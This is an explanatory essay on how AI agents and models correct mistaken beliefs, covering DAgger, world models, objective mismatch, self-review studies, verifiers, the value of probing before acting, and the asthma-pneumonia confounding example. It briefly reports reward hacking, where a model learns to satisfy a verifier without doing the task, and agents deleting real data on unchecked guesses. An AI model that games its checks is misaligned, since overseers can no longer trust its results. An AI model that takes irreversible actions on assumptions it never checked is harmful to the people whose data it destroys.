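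Noise causes a different problem. Suppose that a cart's predicted position is typically wrong by 0.2 m after 10 commands, while its sensor is typically wrong by 0.5 m. A cart that believes every reading replaces a small error with a larger one. If the errors are independent, the best it can do is to move its estimate part of the way towards the reading, by the fraction

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.14

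which reduces the typical error only from 0.20 m to about 0.19 m. A Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, repeats this weighting at every reading. Something similar can happen to a language agent that writes software. If a test fails at random one time in five, an agent that treats each failure as a bug will sometimes rewrite code that was working.

### Why a model fails where a new plan goes

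A system can correct its model by fitting it to a record of what happened, but a better plan usually leads to situations the record does not cover. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) illustrates this with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to an expert's flights, so it is accurate near the expert's path. The controller they derive from the model flies slightly differently, drifts off that path, and then relies on the model where it is inaccurate. Model exploitation can even draw the controller to such places.

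Ross had already worked on this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's choices. If the program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the task lasts T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. T is squared for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. One mistake can take the program into situations the expert never met, where it may be wrong at every remaining step.

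In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which expected mistakes grow roughly with the square of the sequence length. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time and has an error rate of 0.1% when its input includes the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous answer instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. In 200 steps it gives 17.7, almost four times as many for twice the length.

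Their solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task. The program trains on the situations the expert met and the actions it chose.
2. The program performs the task itself and records the situations it gets into, including those that follow from its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds the new examples to all the old ones and trains again on the whole set.
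5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the researchers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the limit grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the limit is back to T²ε.

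The experiments used video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program trained only on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a program that only imitated the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and never demonstrated how to get past it from right beside it. In both games, more data of the same kind barely helped, but a modest amount from the program's own failures improved its play.

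DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation on request. Ross and Bagnell's extension to world models mostly avoids this need, because the model learns to predict what happens next, and the system observes the right answer each time it acts. The system finds the best policy under its current model and runs it in the real environment. It then adds the resulting transitions to the record, along with an equal number from an exploration source, such as an expert's flights, and refits the model to all the data.

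Their analysis shows what this achieves. If the system fits its model once, to a fixed set of data, then compared with any reference policy

extra cost ≤ planning error + ½(c_new + c_ref) × H × ε

where ε is the model's average prediction error on the data, and H grows with the square of the planning horizon, as in the simulation lemma. The number c_new is the largest ratio between how often the new policy gets into any situation and how often that situation appears in the data, and c_ref is the same ratio for the reference policy. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, c_new is at least 100. If the data never include it, c_new has no limit, and the guarantee is empty. With repeated data collection, c_new drops out of the formula. Either the system finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen type can fit the combined data well, in which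 case the engineers know that they need a different type of model.

Ross and Bagnell compared their method with fitting a model once on a simulated helicopter, using three sources of exploration data. At hovering, their method did well with all three sources, while the one-time fit did well with only one. Their method eventually hovered better than the expert controller, because strong simulated gusts kept pushing the helicopter into states where the expert's simplified model was less accurate. An older method that used the expert's flights only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped improving. The system therefore needs data from other sources as well as from its own behaviour.

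*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, which treats multi-step prediction as a kind of imitation and grows its dataset as DAgger does to reduce the errors that build up over a rollout.

### Getting more from each real step

Real actions are slow and sometimes dangerous, so designers want a system to learn as much as possible from each one. Around 1990, Richard Sutton proposed a method for this called Dyna. After each real step, the system uses what happened to update both its policy and its model. It then generates simulated steps with the model and learns from them as though they were real. The simulated steps contain no new information about the world, but they let the system work out more of the consequences of what it has seen.

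Bayrooti and colleagues use a modern version. Their system improves its policy on short rollouts, runs the policy in the real environment for one episode, and then retrains the model.

This sort of loop corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If the model overrates a route, the policy takes it and the outcome reveals the mistake, but the policy avoids a good route that the model underrates, so it never gathers the evidence to correct the estimate. Bayrooti and colleagues therefore make their system optimistic, favouring high-reward outcomes among those the model treats as plausible. This is the opposite of the penalty on uncertainty that offline systems use. They found that optimism sped up learning considerably where rewards were rare, actions carried a penalty, or parts of the environment were hard to reach.

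### A better predictor can be a worse planner

Suppose one world model is exactly right at 999 places on a track and wrong by a metre at one more, the edge of a drop. A second model is wrong by a centimetre everywhere. The first model's average error is a millimetre, a tenth of the second's, but the cart that uses it goes over the edge.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Engineers usually train a world model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to earn reward, which is a different objective. The researchers trained 1,000 models of a simple simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart, and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. When they tested predictions on data from across the full range of states, they found no clear relation between a model's accuracy and its controller's reward.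 On data from expert runs, better prediction tended to go with higher reward, though with a lot of scatter.

They then made one model worse for planning without making it a worse predictor. They took a pole-balancing model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the model's score for predicting the next state rose slightly. An optimizer had to search for this change, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible. The scatter among the ordinary models is better evidence that the problem arises without a deliberate search. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research also found that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

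One remedy is to give more weight in training to states near the best path. In the 2020 experiments this helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path beforehand, which is usually what the planner is trying to find. Focusing too narrowly on that path also hurt, because the controller then couldn't recover when it strayed. So to judge a model for planning, developers have to run its plans and check the results as well as measure its prediction error.

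### Learning a long task from recordings

This suggests that a system has to act in the world to learn to act well. The video game Minecraft, in which players explore a large world and make tools, is a good test. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that an agent called Dreamer learned to find diamonds without human examples, by playing the game for up to 100 million steps.

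Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without live play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a world model to predict the video, then trained the agent to imitate the players and recognize when it had completed a subtask. Finally, the agent practised by trial and error inside the world model, with a training term that kept it close to the imitated behaviour.

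Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long test games, each in a new random world. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them, but it got a diamond in only 0.7%, which is far from reliable. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built by imitation from Gemma 3, a Google model of images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. The comparison is fair in that neither agent could learn from live play, and it suggests that practice in a learned model helps beyond imitation alone.

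An agent therefore doesn't have to interact with the world to learn a long task, at least in this game. The result is still consistent with the claim that an agent needs observations, because the recordings are observations of what the contractors did and how the game responded, including what went wrong. Dreamer 4 also received the screen image throughout each test, so it could adjust its plan as it went, but it could not use the results of its own play to correct its world model.

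When a person tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked, but items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Hafner and colleagues trained the model's predictions on an even sample of the recordings and left out the extra clips of successful play, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict too many of them. The contractors' recordings can't show what happens when an agent tries something none of the contractors did. Hafner and colleagues needed 1,000 live games to find out how well the agent played.

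### Learned dynamics for a language agent

A language agent that wrongly predicts that an action will open a door may go on planning as if the door were open. To catch such errors, Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, add a learned world model to the agent. Their system, Hybrid-WM, uses a small neural network trained on the task's true transitions. The agent chooses an action and lists the items it predicts will change. The system then divides the number of items that both the agent and the network predict will change by the number that either predicts will change. If the result is low, the agent has to reconsider. After the action, the agent observes the real state.

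Across four kinds of planning task, including workflows and recovery from failures, Hybrid-WM completed 83.8% of tasks. An agent that replanned without the network completed 66.8%, and the best planner that used only the network completed 62.5%. However, Song and Cai ran these tests with a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rather than with an actual language model.

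Their tests with the real GPT-4o-mini show a smaller benefit. In one test covering all four kinds of task, the agent completed every task with or without the network. The network cut the share of items whose state the agent mispredicted from 17.6% to 3.5%, but increased the amount of text processed by about 20%. In a separate comparison on one of the four kinds, the success rate was 75.5% without the network and 79.5% with it. In a third test, which involved following links through a database of facts, the network raised the success rate from 83.3% to 87.2%, but the agent still mispredicted 79.7% of states. In the first test, the agent without the network finished every task despite getting about one prediction in six wrong, probably because it saw the true state before each decision. For short tasks with reliable readings, correcting the plan may be enough.

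Objective mismatch appears here too. In the simulated runs, the combined system reached 77.7% success with a network that predicted 69.8% of transitions correctly, and 77.1% with one that predicted 99.2% correctly.

### Training language models on checkable outcomes

A language model has no separate world model to refit, so its developers correct the whole network. They need a verifier, a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects its output, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. In reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes, the model attempts a problem, the verifier scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

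One common method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight programs and two pass the tests. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average score is 0.25. Each passing program gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training raises the probability of the text in the passing programs and lowers it for the others, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

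The ReAct experiments included a simpler version of this method. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 runs in which the agent had reached the correct answer and trained smaller models to imitate them. This training moved ReAct from the worst of four methods for these models to the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed a 62-billion-parameter model using any of the prompting methods. AlphaProof used the full method, with a formal proving system as the verifier.

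Like DAgger, training a model on its own attempts lets it practise in the situations that its earlier steps create, including bad ones, instead of only continuing an expert's correct work. But the feedback is much less detailed. DAgger's expert gives the right action for every situation, while a verifier may give a single pass or fail for thousands of steps. Training then discourages correct steps in failed attempts and reinforces lucky mistakes in successful ones, and these errors tend to average out only over many attempts. A model can also learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task.

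Feedback usually corrects a model's parameters before release, since developers generally keep them fixed while people use the model. If an agent finds during a task that a tool has changed or an assumption was wrong, it can revise its plan and take notes, but this doesn't change what it learned in training.

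## Checking an assumption before acting on it

Feedback from an outcome comes too late when the action can't be undone. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database because it believes the database is a test copy. If that belief is false, the agent will find out only after the data are gone. Agents have deleted real data on guesses like this. Before acting, the agent could reread its own reasoning, submit its plan to a verifier, or probe, which means taking an action that reveals the state of the world without changing it. Here a probe might be a query that lists which programs use the database.

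| Check | What it compares | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The reasoning with itself and with what the model already knows | Slips, contradictions, overlooked facts | A false belief that fits everything else the model believes |
| Verifier | The output with fixed rules | Any breach of those rules | Rules or problem statements that don't match what people meant |
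| Probe | A belief with the world | A false belief about whatever the agent inspects | Anything the agent doesn't think to inspect, or that changes afterwards |

The agent can answer the question about the database only by running the probe, because reasoning alone can't supply the answer. A deletion command can be well formed whichever database it names.

### Rereading the argument

Around 2023, several research groups reported that language models improved their answers by criticizing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without that help. The model answered a question, then reviewed and revised its answer up to twice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school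 mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopping once the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

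Without the stop signal, every score fell. The gains with the signal are also less impressive than they look. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options, so a program that kept GPT-3.5's correct answers and made two random guesses among the remaining options for each wrong one would have reached about 88%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply on those questions partly because a request to look for problems pushes a model towards another option, and the wrong options often look relevant. Milder wording reduced accuracy less. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy fell only from 84% to 83.5% after two rounds. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the mathematics problems. The debate, which used nine responses, raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

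A little algebra shows why review is risky for a model that is already good. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, and suppose that a review repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × spoil rate

If half of the model's answers are right before revision (a = 0.5), revising them raises accuracy as long as the model corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At a = 0.95, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the model must correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

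Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how well GPT-4 could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, using puzzles that a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must get different colours. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to propose an answer and criticize it, while in other runs a program did the checking. The figures are the number solved out of 100.

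| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies right or wrong | Program checks up to 25 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

GPT-4 usually did worse when it checked its own answers because it rejected correct ones, including 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-checking helped. So even the 2024 evidence showed only that self-review fails when the reviewer is bad at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

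### Models trained to reason at length

Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the models often appear to recheck their work in these chains. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what this rechecking achieves. They collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, used another language model to mark every point where a candidate answer appeared, and compared each candidate with the next.

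More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, 17% to 48% of the text came after the first candidate answer, and this text raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. The gain is small, but models from 2023 had lost accuracy when they rechecked. Oddly, the newer models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

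This method counts only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model notices a slip halfway through its calculation and fixes it, the attempt counts as right first time. The study shows that reconsidering a finished answer rarely matters, but it doesn't measure how much correction happens earlier. Training experiments by Kang and colleagues are consistent with this. Two smaller models learned from examples that contained either one candidate answer or six. The six-answer examples made them about 4 percentage points more accurate, almost entirely because their first answers improved.

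A long chain of reasoning can also be a sign of an early mistake. *Re²* (2026) introduces a training method that lets a model abandon an attempt and start again. The paper reports that under a standard method, wrong chains were noticeably longer than right ones, because in many of them the model tried to patch a flawed beginning.

Training can improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes a method that turns superficial rechecking into real corrections, but it requires known answers, does little for the smallest models, and can lead a model to "correct" valid steps. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers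 with CoT Reasoning* (2025) found in experiments with tiny networks that reflection improves accuracy as long as the model doesn't reject too many correct steps, as the formula above predicts.

It may also help to review a case separately from solving it. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports a gap between the two tasks on tax cases in four models that reason step by step. The models tended to keep their answers when solving. The paper's remedy is a separate request to check only whether the case is consistent, with no calculation.

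Later results partly justify the "yet" in Huang and colleagues' title. But mathematics problems are the most favourable case for review, because each contains everything needed to solve it. An agent that reviews its plan to delete a database can, at best, notice that it never established which database it would be deleting.

### Proof checkers and model judges

The program that checked GPT-4's puzzle answers never accepted a wrong one, so more attempts could only help. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from making many guesses and reliably picking out a right one, and that the content of the criticism hardly mattered. Blocksworld looks like an exception, because the score rose to 87 when the program named the first faulty step, compared with 60 when it reported only right or wrong.

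In mathematics the equivalent is a proof checker such as Lean. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as written. Those assumptions can still be false, so Lean would accept the valid but unsound argument for Vulcan.

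In pure mathematics, the usual danger is that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Someone might write a − b < 3 to state that two numbers differ by less than 3. With a = 2 and b = 100, this is true in Lean because 2 − 100 is 0, even though the numbers differ by 98. A contradictory assumption is worse, because any conclusion follows from it. If the author means that x lies between 2 and 5 but types "x < 2 and x > 5", no number qualifies, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A person still has to read the statement. That is normally much less work than reading the proof, which is why proof checkers are so useful for long machine-written arguments, but the statement may depend on many definitions that also need reading.

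Language models that translate ordinary English into formal logic can also make such mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of logic problems. When a model did the whole job at once, the software accepted its formal code in 87% to 99% of cases. In the basic version of that set-up, accuracy was 85% to 87% on one set and 70% to 72% on the other. Much of the shortfall came from caution, as the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases. When they answered true or false, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. That figure dropped to between 70% and 91% when the work was split into two stages. If a model's proof is accepted but its answer is wrong, either the formal problem did not match the English one or the test's answer key is wrong.

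Most tasks have no formal rules to check against, so developers often ask a language model to act as judge. This works moderately well for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models came within about 10% of the leading ones in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and flawed proofs. However, the smaller models accepted more flawed proofs. The instructions also mattered a great deal, with one set lowering GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%.

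A judge also needs access to the evidence. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that use the last five screenshots to judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were acceptances of failed runs. For runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the final screenshots can't confirm that the agent did everything earlier in a long task. Better reasoning would not supply the missing information, and explicit reasoning made little difference to the strongest judges. Adding more screenshots didn't steadily improve the results either, so the judges may also have trouble using the evidence they are given.

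### What a probe is worth

Checking an assumption takes time and sometimes money, so an agent shouldn't check every one. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected result of the best decision made with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. A check is worthwhile if this value outweighs the time and money the check takes.

Suppose that the agent is 95% sure that the database is a test copy. A correct deletion is worth 1, leaving the database alone is worth 0, and a probe that is always right costs 0.1. Deleting real data costs 1,000. Without a probe, deletion has an expected result of

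0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05

so the agent should leave the database alone and get 0. With a probe, it deletes only if the database turns out to be a test copy, which gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The information is therefore worth 0.95, or 0.85 after paying for the probe.

If a backup exists and a wrong deletion loses only 1, deleting without a probe gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A probe still raises the result to 0.95, but the information is now worth only 0.05. That is less than the penalty for running the probe, so the agent should skip it.

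If a wrong deletion causes a loss of C, the information is worth 0.05C or 0.95, whichever is smaller. The probe is worth running once C is above 2. Beyond C = 19, the information's value stays at 0.95, because an agent without a probe wouldn't delete anything, and the probe can only recover the missed benefit.

Both assumptions behind these figures can fail. Suppose the probe always recognizes a test copy but mistakes real data for a test copy 1% of the time. With C = 1,000, deleting after a favourable reading gives 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.45, so the probe is still worth having. If it makes that mistake 2% of the time, the result is −0.05. The probe is then worth nothing, because the agent should leave the database alone whatever the probe shows.

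The agent's confidence can also be wrong, and overconfidence leads it to skip the checks that would reveal the error. If the agent were 99.995% sure, the value of the probe by the same calculation would be 0.05 even with C = 1,000, and the agent would delete without looking. If agents with that much confidence are right only 95% of the time, each such decision has an expected result of −49.05.

### Choosing which beliefs to probe

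An agent on a long task has many beliefs that may have gone out of date, and every probe uses up a step. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a method called EnvProbe for choosing among them. The agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as which tools are available or which doors are open. Before each action it gives every belief four scores between 0 and 1:

- how important the belief is to the task
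- how directly the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last checked it
- how unsure the agent reports being about it

The agent adds up each belief's scores and picks the belief with the highest total. If that total passes a threshold and the agent has probes left, it looks up the true value, corrects the belief and plans again; otherwise it acts.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three simulated environments where they could compare every belief with the truth. With EnvProbe, fewer than half of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end: 43.1% on tasks that involved chains of tools and 34.1% on tasks about locations and routes. For an agent that probed at regular intervals, the figures were 31.3% and 30.3%.

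On the location tasks, one comparison puts the agent without probes at 38.7%, higher than EnvProbe's score, although the abstract reports a substantial improvement over agents that never probe. The comparisons may not use the same runs, since another method scores 35.2% in one comparison and 30.3% in another. In a separate count for the tool tasks, none of EnvProbe's probes had corrected a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in the scoring, but the source of the gain on those tasks remains unclear.

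Removing one score at a time is more informative. Without the importance score, accuracy on the tool tasks fell from 43.1% to 27.1%, and without the dependence score it fell to 31.0%. Without the agent's own report of how unsure it was, accuracy rose to 48.8%. A method that checks only the beliefs the agent says it is unsure of cannot catch its confident mistakes.

However, dropping the uncertainty score also cut the rate of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute the drop to agents using steps to correct their beliefs, which leaves fewer for the task itself. Suppose a task takes 10 useful actions, about half of all actions are useful, and the agent has 30 steps. If it spends 15 steps on probes, it can expect only 7.5 useful actions from the rest, so its chance of finishing is at most 75%.

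### Keeping predictions apart from facts

A learned world model can often predict a missing fact with less effort than the agent would need to look it up, but the agent may then plan with that prediction as if it had observed it. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) prevents this by keeping observed facts and predictions in separate lists.

An agent might have to cool an apple and put it in a microwave. It starts with several candidate plans, each with a list of conditions that must hold, such as where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. For each unknown condition, a predictor estimates how likely it is to be true and how reliable that estimate is. If the likelihood is close to 50%, or the estimate is unreliable, the agent goes and looks. Otherwise it uses the prediction to discard plans that require the opposite. Each prediction is based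 only on observed facts, not on other predictions.

Before the agent carries out a plan, a verifier checks that every condition has been observed or follows logically from observations. It doesn't accept predictions as evidence, so a wrong prediction can make the system reject a good plan but not approve a bad one. If the verifier's logic is sound and the starting observations are correct, an approved plan will work with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates of the later observations. With ten later observations, each wrong at most 1% of the time, that probability is at least 90%. Qu notes that a system that consistently misreads what it sees would still have problems. Some of the agent's checks also change the world slightly, such as opening a cupboard to see what is inside.

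The system completed 98.7% of ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. An earlier system, WALL-E 2.0, completed 98.3%, a difference of less than one task. Qu's system also used a predictor from the WALL-E family, so the two are not independent. It completed 88% at first and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from its failures. The strict rule's contribution is clearer from a test in which Qu removed the verifier and let predictions approve plans. The failure rate rose from 2 to 9, and the number of times the agent had to replan rose from 3 to 6.

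### Looking for evidence against an action

In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue that a wrong action can pass every check meant to confirm it. In their example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and reads the guest list on the invitation. Both checks support its plan, so it sends out the payment requests, but one guest had cancelled by message. Their method, BLACKSWAN, looks for evidence that the action is wrong. The name alludes to Karl Popper's point that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans have been seen.

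Whenever the agent drafts an action that would change something, BLACKSWAN holds it back and goes through three steps:

1. Expect. The agent writes down what this action, taken alone, should accomplish.
2. Suspect. It lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong. An observation must be able to settle each suspicion, and each must concern a particular part of the action, such as a name or an amount. The agent may not look anything up yet.
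3. Test. It looks for evidence on every suspicion, in what it has already seen or with new probes, and marks each one confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

For the dinner bill, the agent might suspect that someone who was invited never came, and search the messages to check. A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent drafts a replacement that goes through the same steps. After three redrafts, the agent runs the last draft even if a suspicion about it has been confirmed. BLACKSWAN therefore makes wrong actions less likely but does not reliably prevent them.

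Oh and colleagues tested it mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions in total. The harder "challenge" tasks need apps that don't appear in the training tasks. The researchers compared their method with ReAct, which acts without a separate check; ACE, which gives the agent written advice drawn from training tasks; and ACCORD, a system by Lai Jiang and colleagues that probes whether the conditions for an action hold. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the model's extended reasoning on or off.

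| Method | Normal, on | Challenge, on | Normal, off | Challenge, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| ACE | 80.2 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| ACCORD | 79.4 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 55.0 |
| BLACKSWAN | 88.3 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 81.5 |

On the challenge tasks, BLACKSWAN did better without extended reasoning than any of the others did with it. The comparison with ACCORD is less certain than it looks in the table. ACCORD's code was not public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and their version scored 63.5%, while the original researchers reported 69.8%. ACCORD also improved with more worked examples in its instructions, from about 55% to 69% on the challenge tasks without extended reasoning. BLACKSWAN's score hardly depended on the examples, so its lead shrinks to about 12 points when both have more of them.

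The two systems differ in many details, so Oh and colleagues also varied the direction of the search within BLACKSWAN. They ran this test on the challenge tasks with extended reasoning off.

| What the agent looks for | List fixed before testing | No list fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for evidence against the action was 5.6 points better than looking for evidence for it, but only when the agent had to commit to its suspicions before testing. When the agent could form suspicions during testing, the two approaches performed almost equally well. This is probably because a model that can choose its doubts during testing raises the ones it is likely to dismiss. Scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data to avoid the same problem.

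ACCORD is instructed to approve actions by default. In the recorded runs, it rejected 8.4% of the actions it checked, while BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4%. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, its checks never covered the app where the mistake was, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's failures.

Most of the results come from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, but Oh and colleagues repeated the AppWorld test with three others, and BLACKSWAN beat ReAct on each. Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed 12.2% of the challenge tasks with ReAct and 27.6% with BLACKSWAN, while the strongest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, improved only from 77.5% to 83.5%. BLACKSWAN's many rejections make it expensive. On the other three models, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as ReAct at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It also puts every change through the same procedure whatever is at stake, whereas a value-of-information calculation would let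 low-stakes, reversible actions through unchecked.

Checking proposed actions does not directly reveal an action that the agent never proposed. Omissions were the most common error for every system in the test. When the agent is about to declare the task finished, BLACKSWAN checks for what might still be undone. It left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BLACKSWAN can't resolve an instruction that has two reasonable meanings, and may keep raising the same doubt about each new draft. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent should then ask the user.

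An agent can settle some suspicions only by taking the action in question. For example, it can't find out by reading whether the network will fail in the middle of a payment. BLACKSWAN marks such suspicions as deferred and lets the action go ahead, so the agent learns the answer from the result.

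## What experiments add to recorded data

BLACKSWAN lets some actions go ahead because only the result can show whether they were right. A system can often avoid the risk of trying an action by studying records of what happened when people took it. But if their reasons for acting also affected the outcome, the records can be misleading about what the action does. More records of the same kind don't fix this, but an experiment does, because the experimenter chooses which cases get the action and can do so by tossing a coin.

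### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, US researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as the riskier 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

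In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the lower death rate by the effective intensive care that asthmatics usually received as soon as they arrived. A rule that asthmatics have a lower risk of death was therefore correct for the patients in the records. But it would have become dangerous if a hospital had used it to send asthmatics home, because they would have lost the care that kept them alive.

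The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could read it to find out what else it had learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph. It was about as accurate as the best alternatives, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. With a model like this, a doctor can delete or redraw a graph that makes no sense. The doctor has to rely on medical knowledge to do this, because the model's predictions for the recorded patients were not wrong.

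The following invented figures show how the pattern arises.

| Patients (invented) | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8,100 | 810 | 10% |

Among patients who got the same care, the asthmatics died more often than the others, at 5% against 3% in intensive care and 20% against 10% in ordinary care. But asthma looks protective overall, with 6.5% of the asthmatics dying compared with 9.3% of the others, because 90% of the asthmatics got intensive care and only 10% of the others did.

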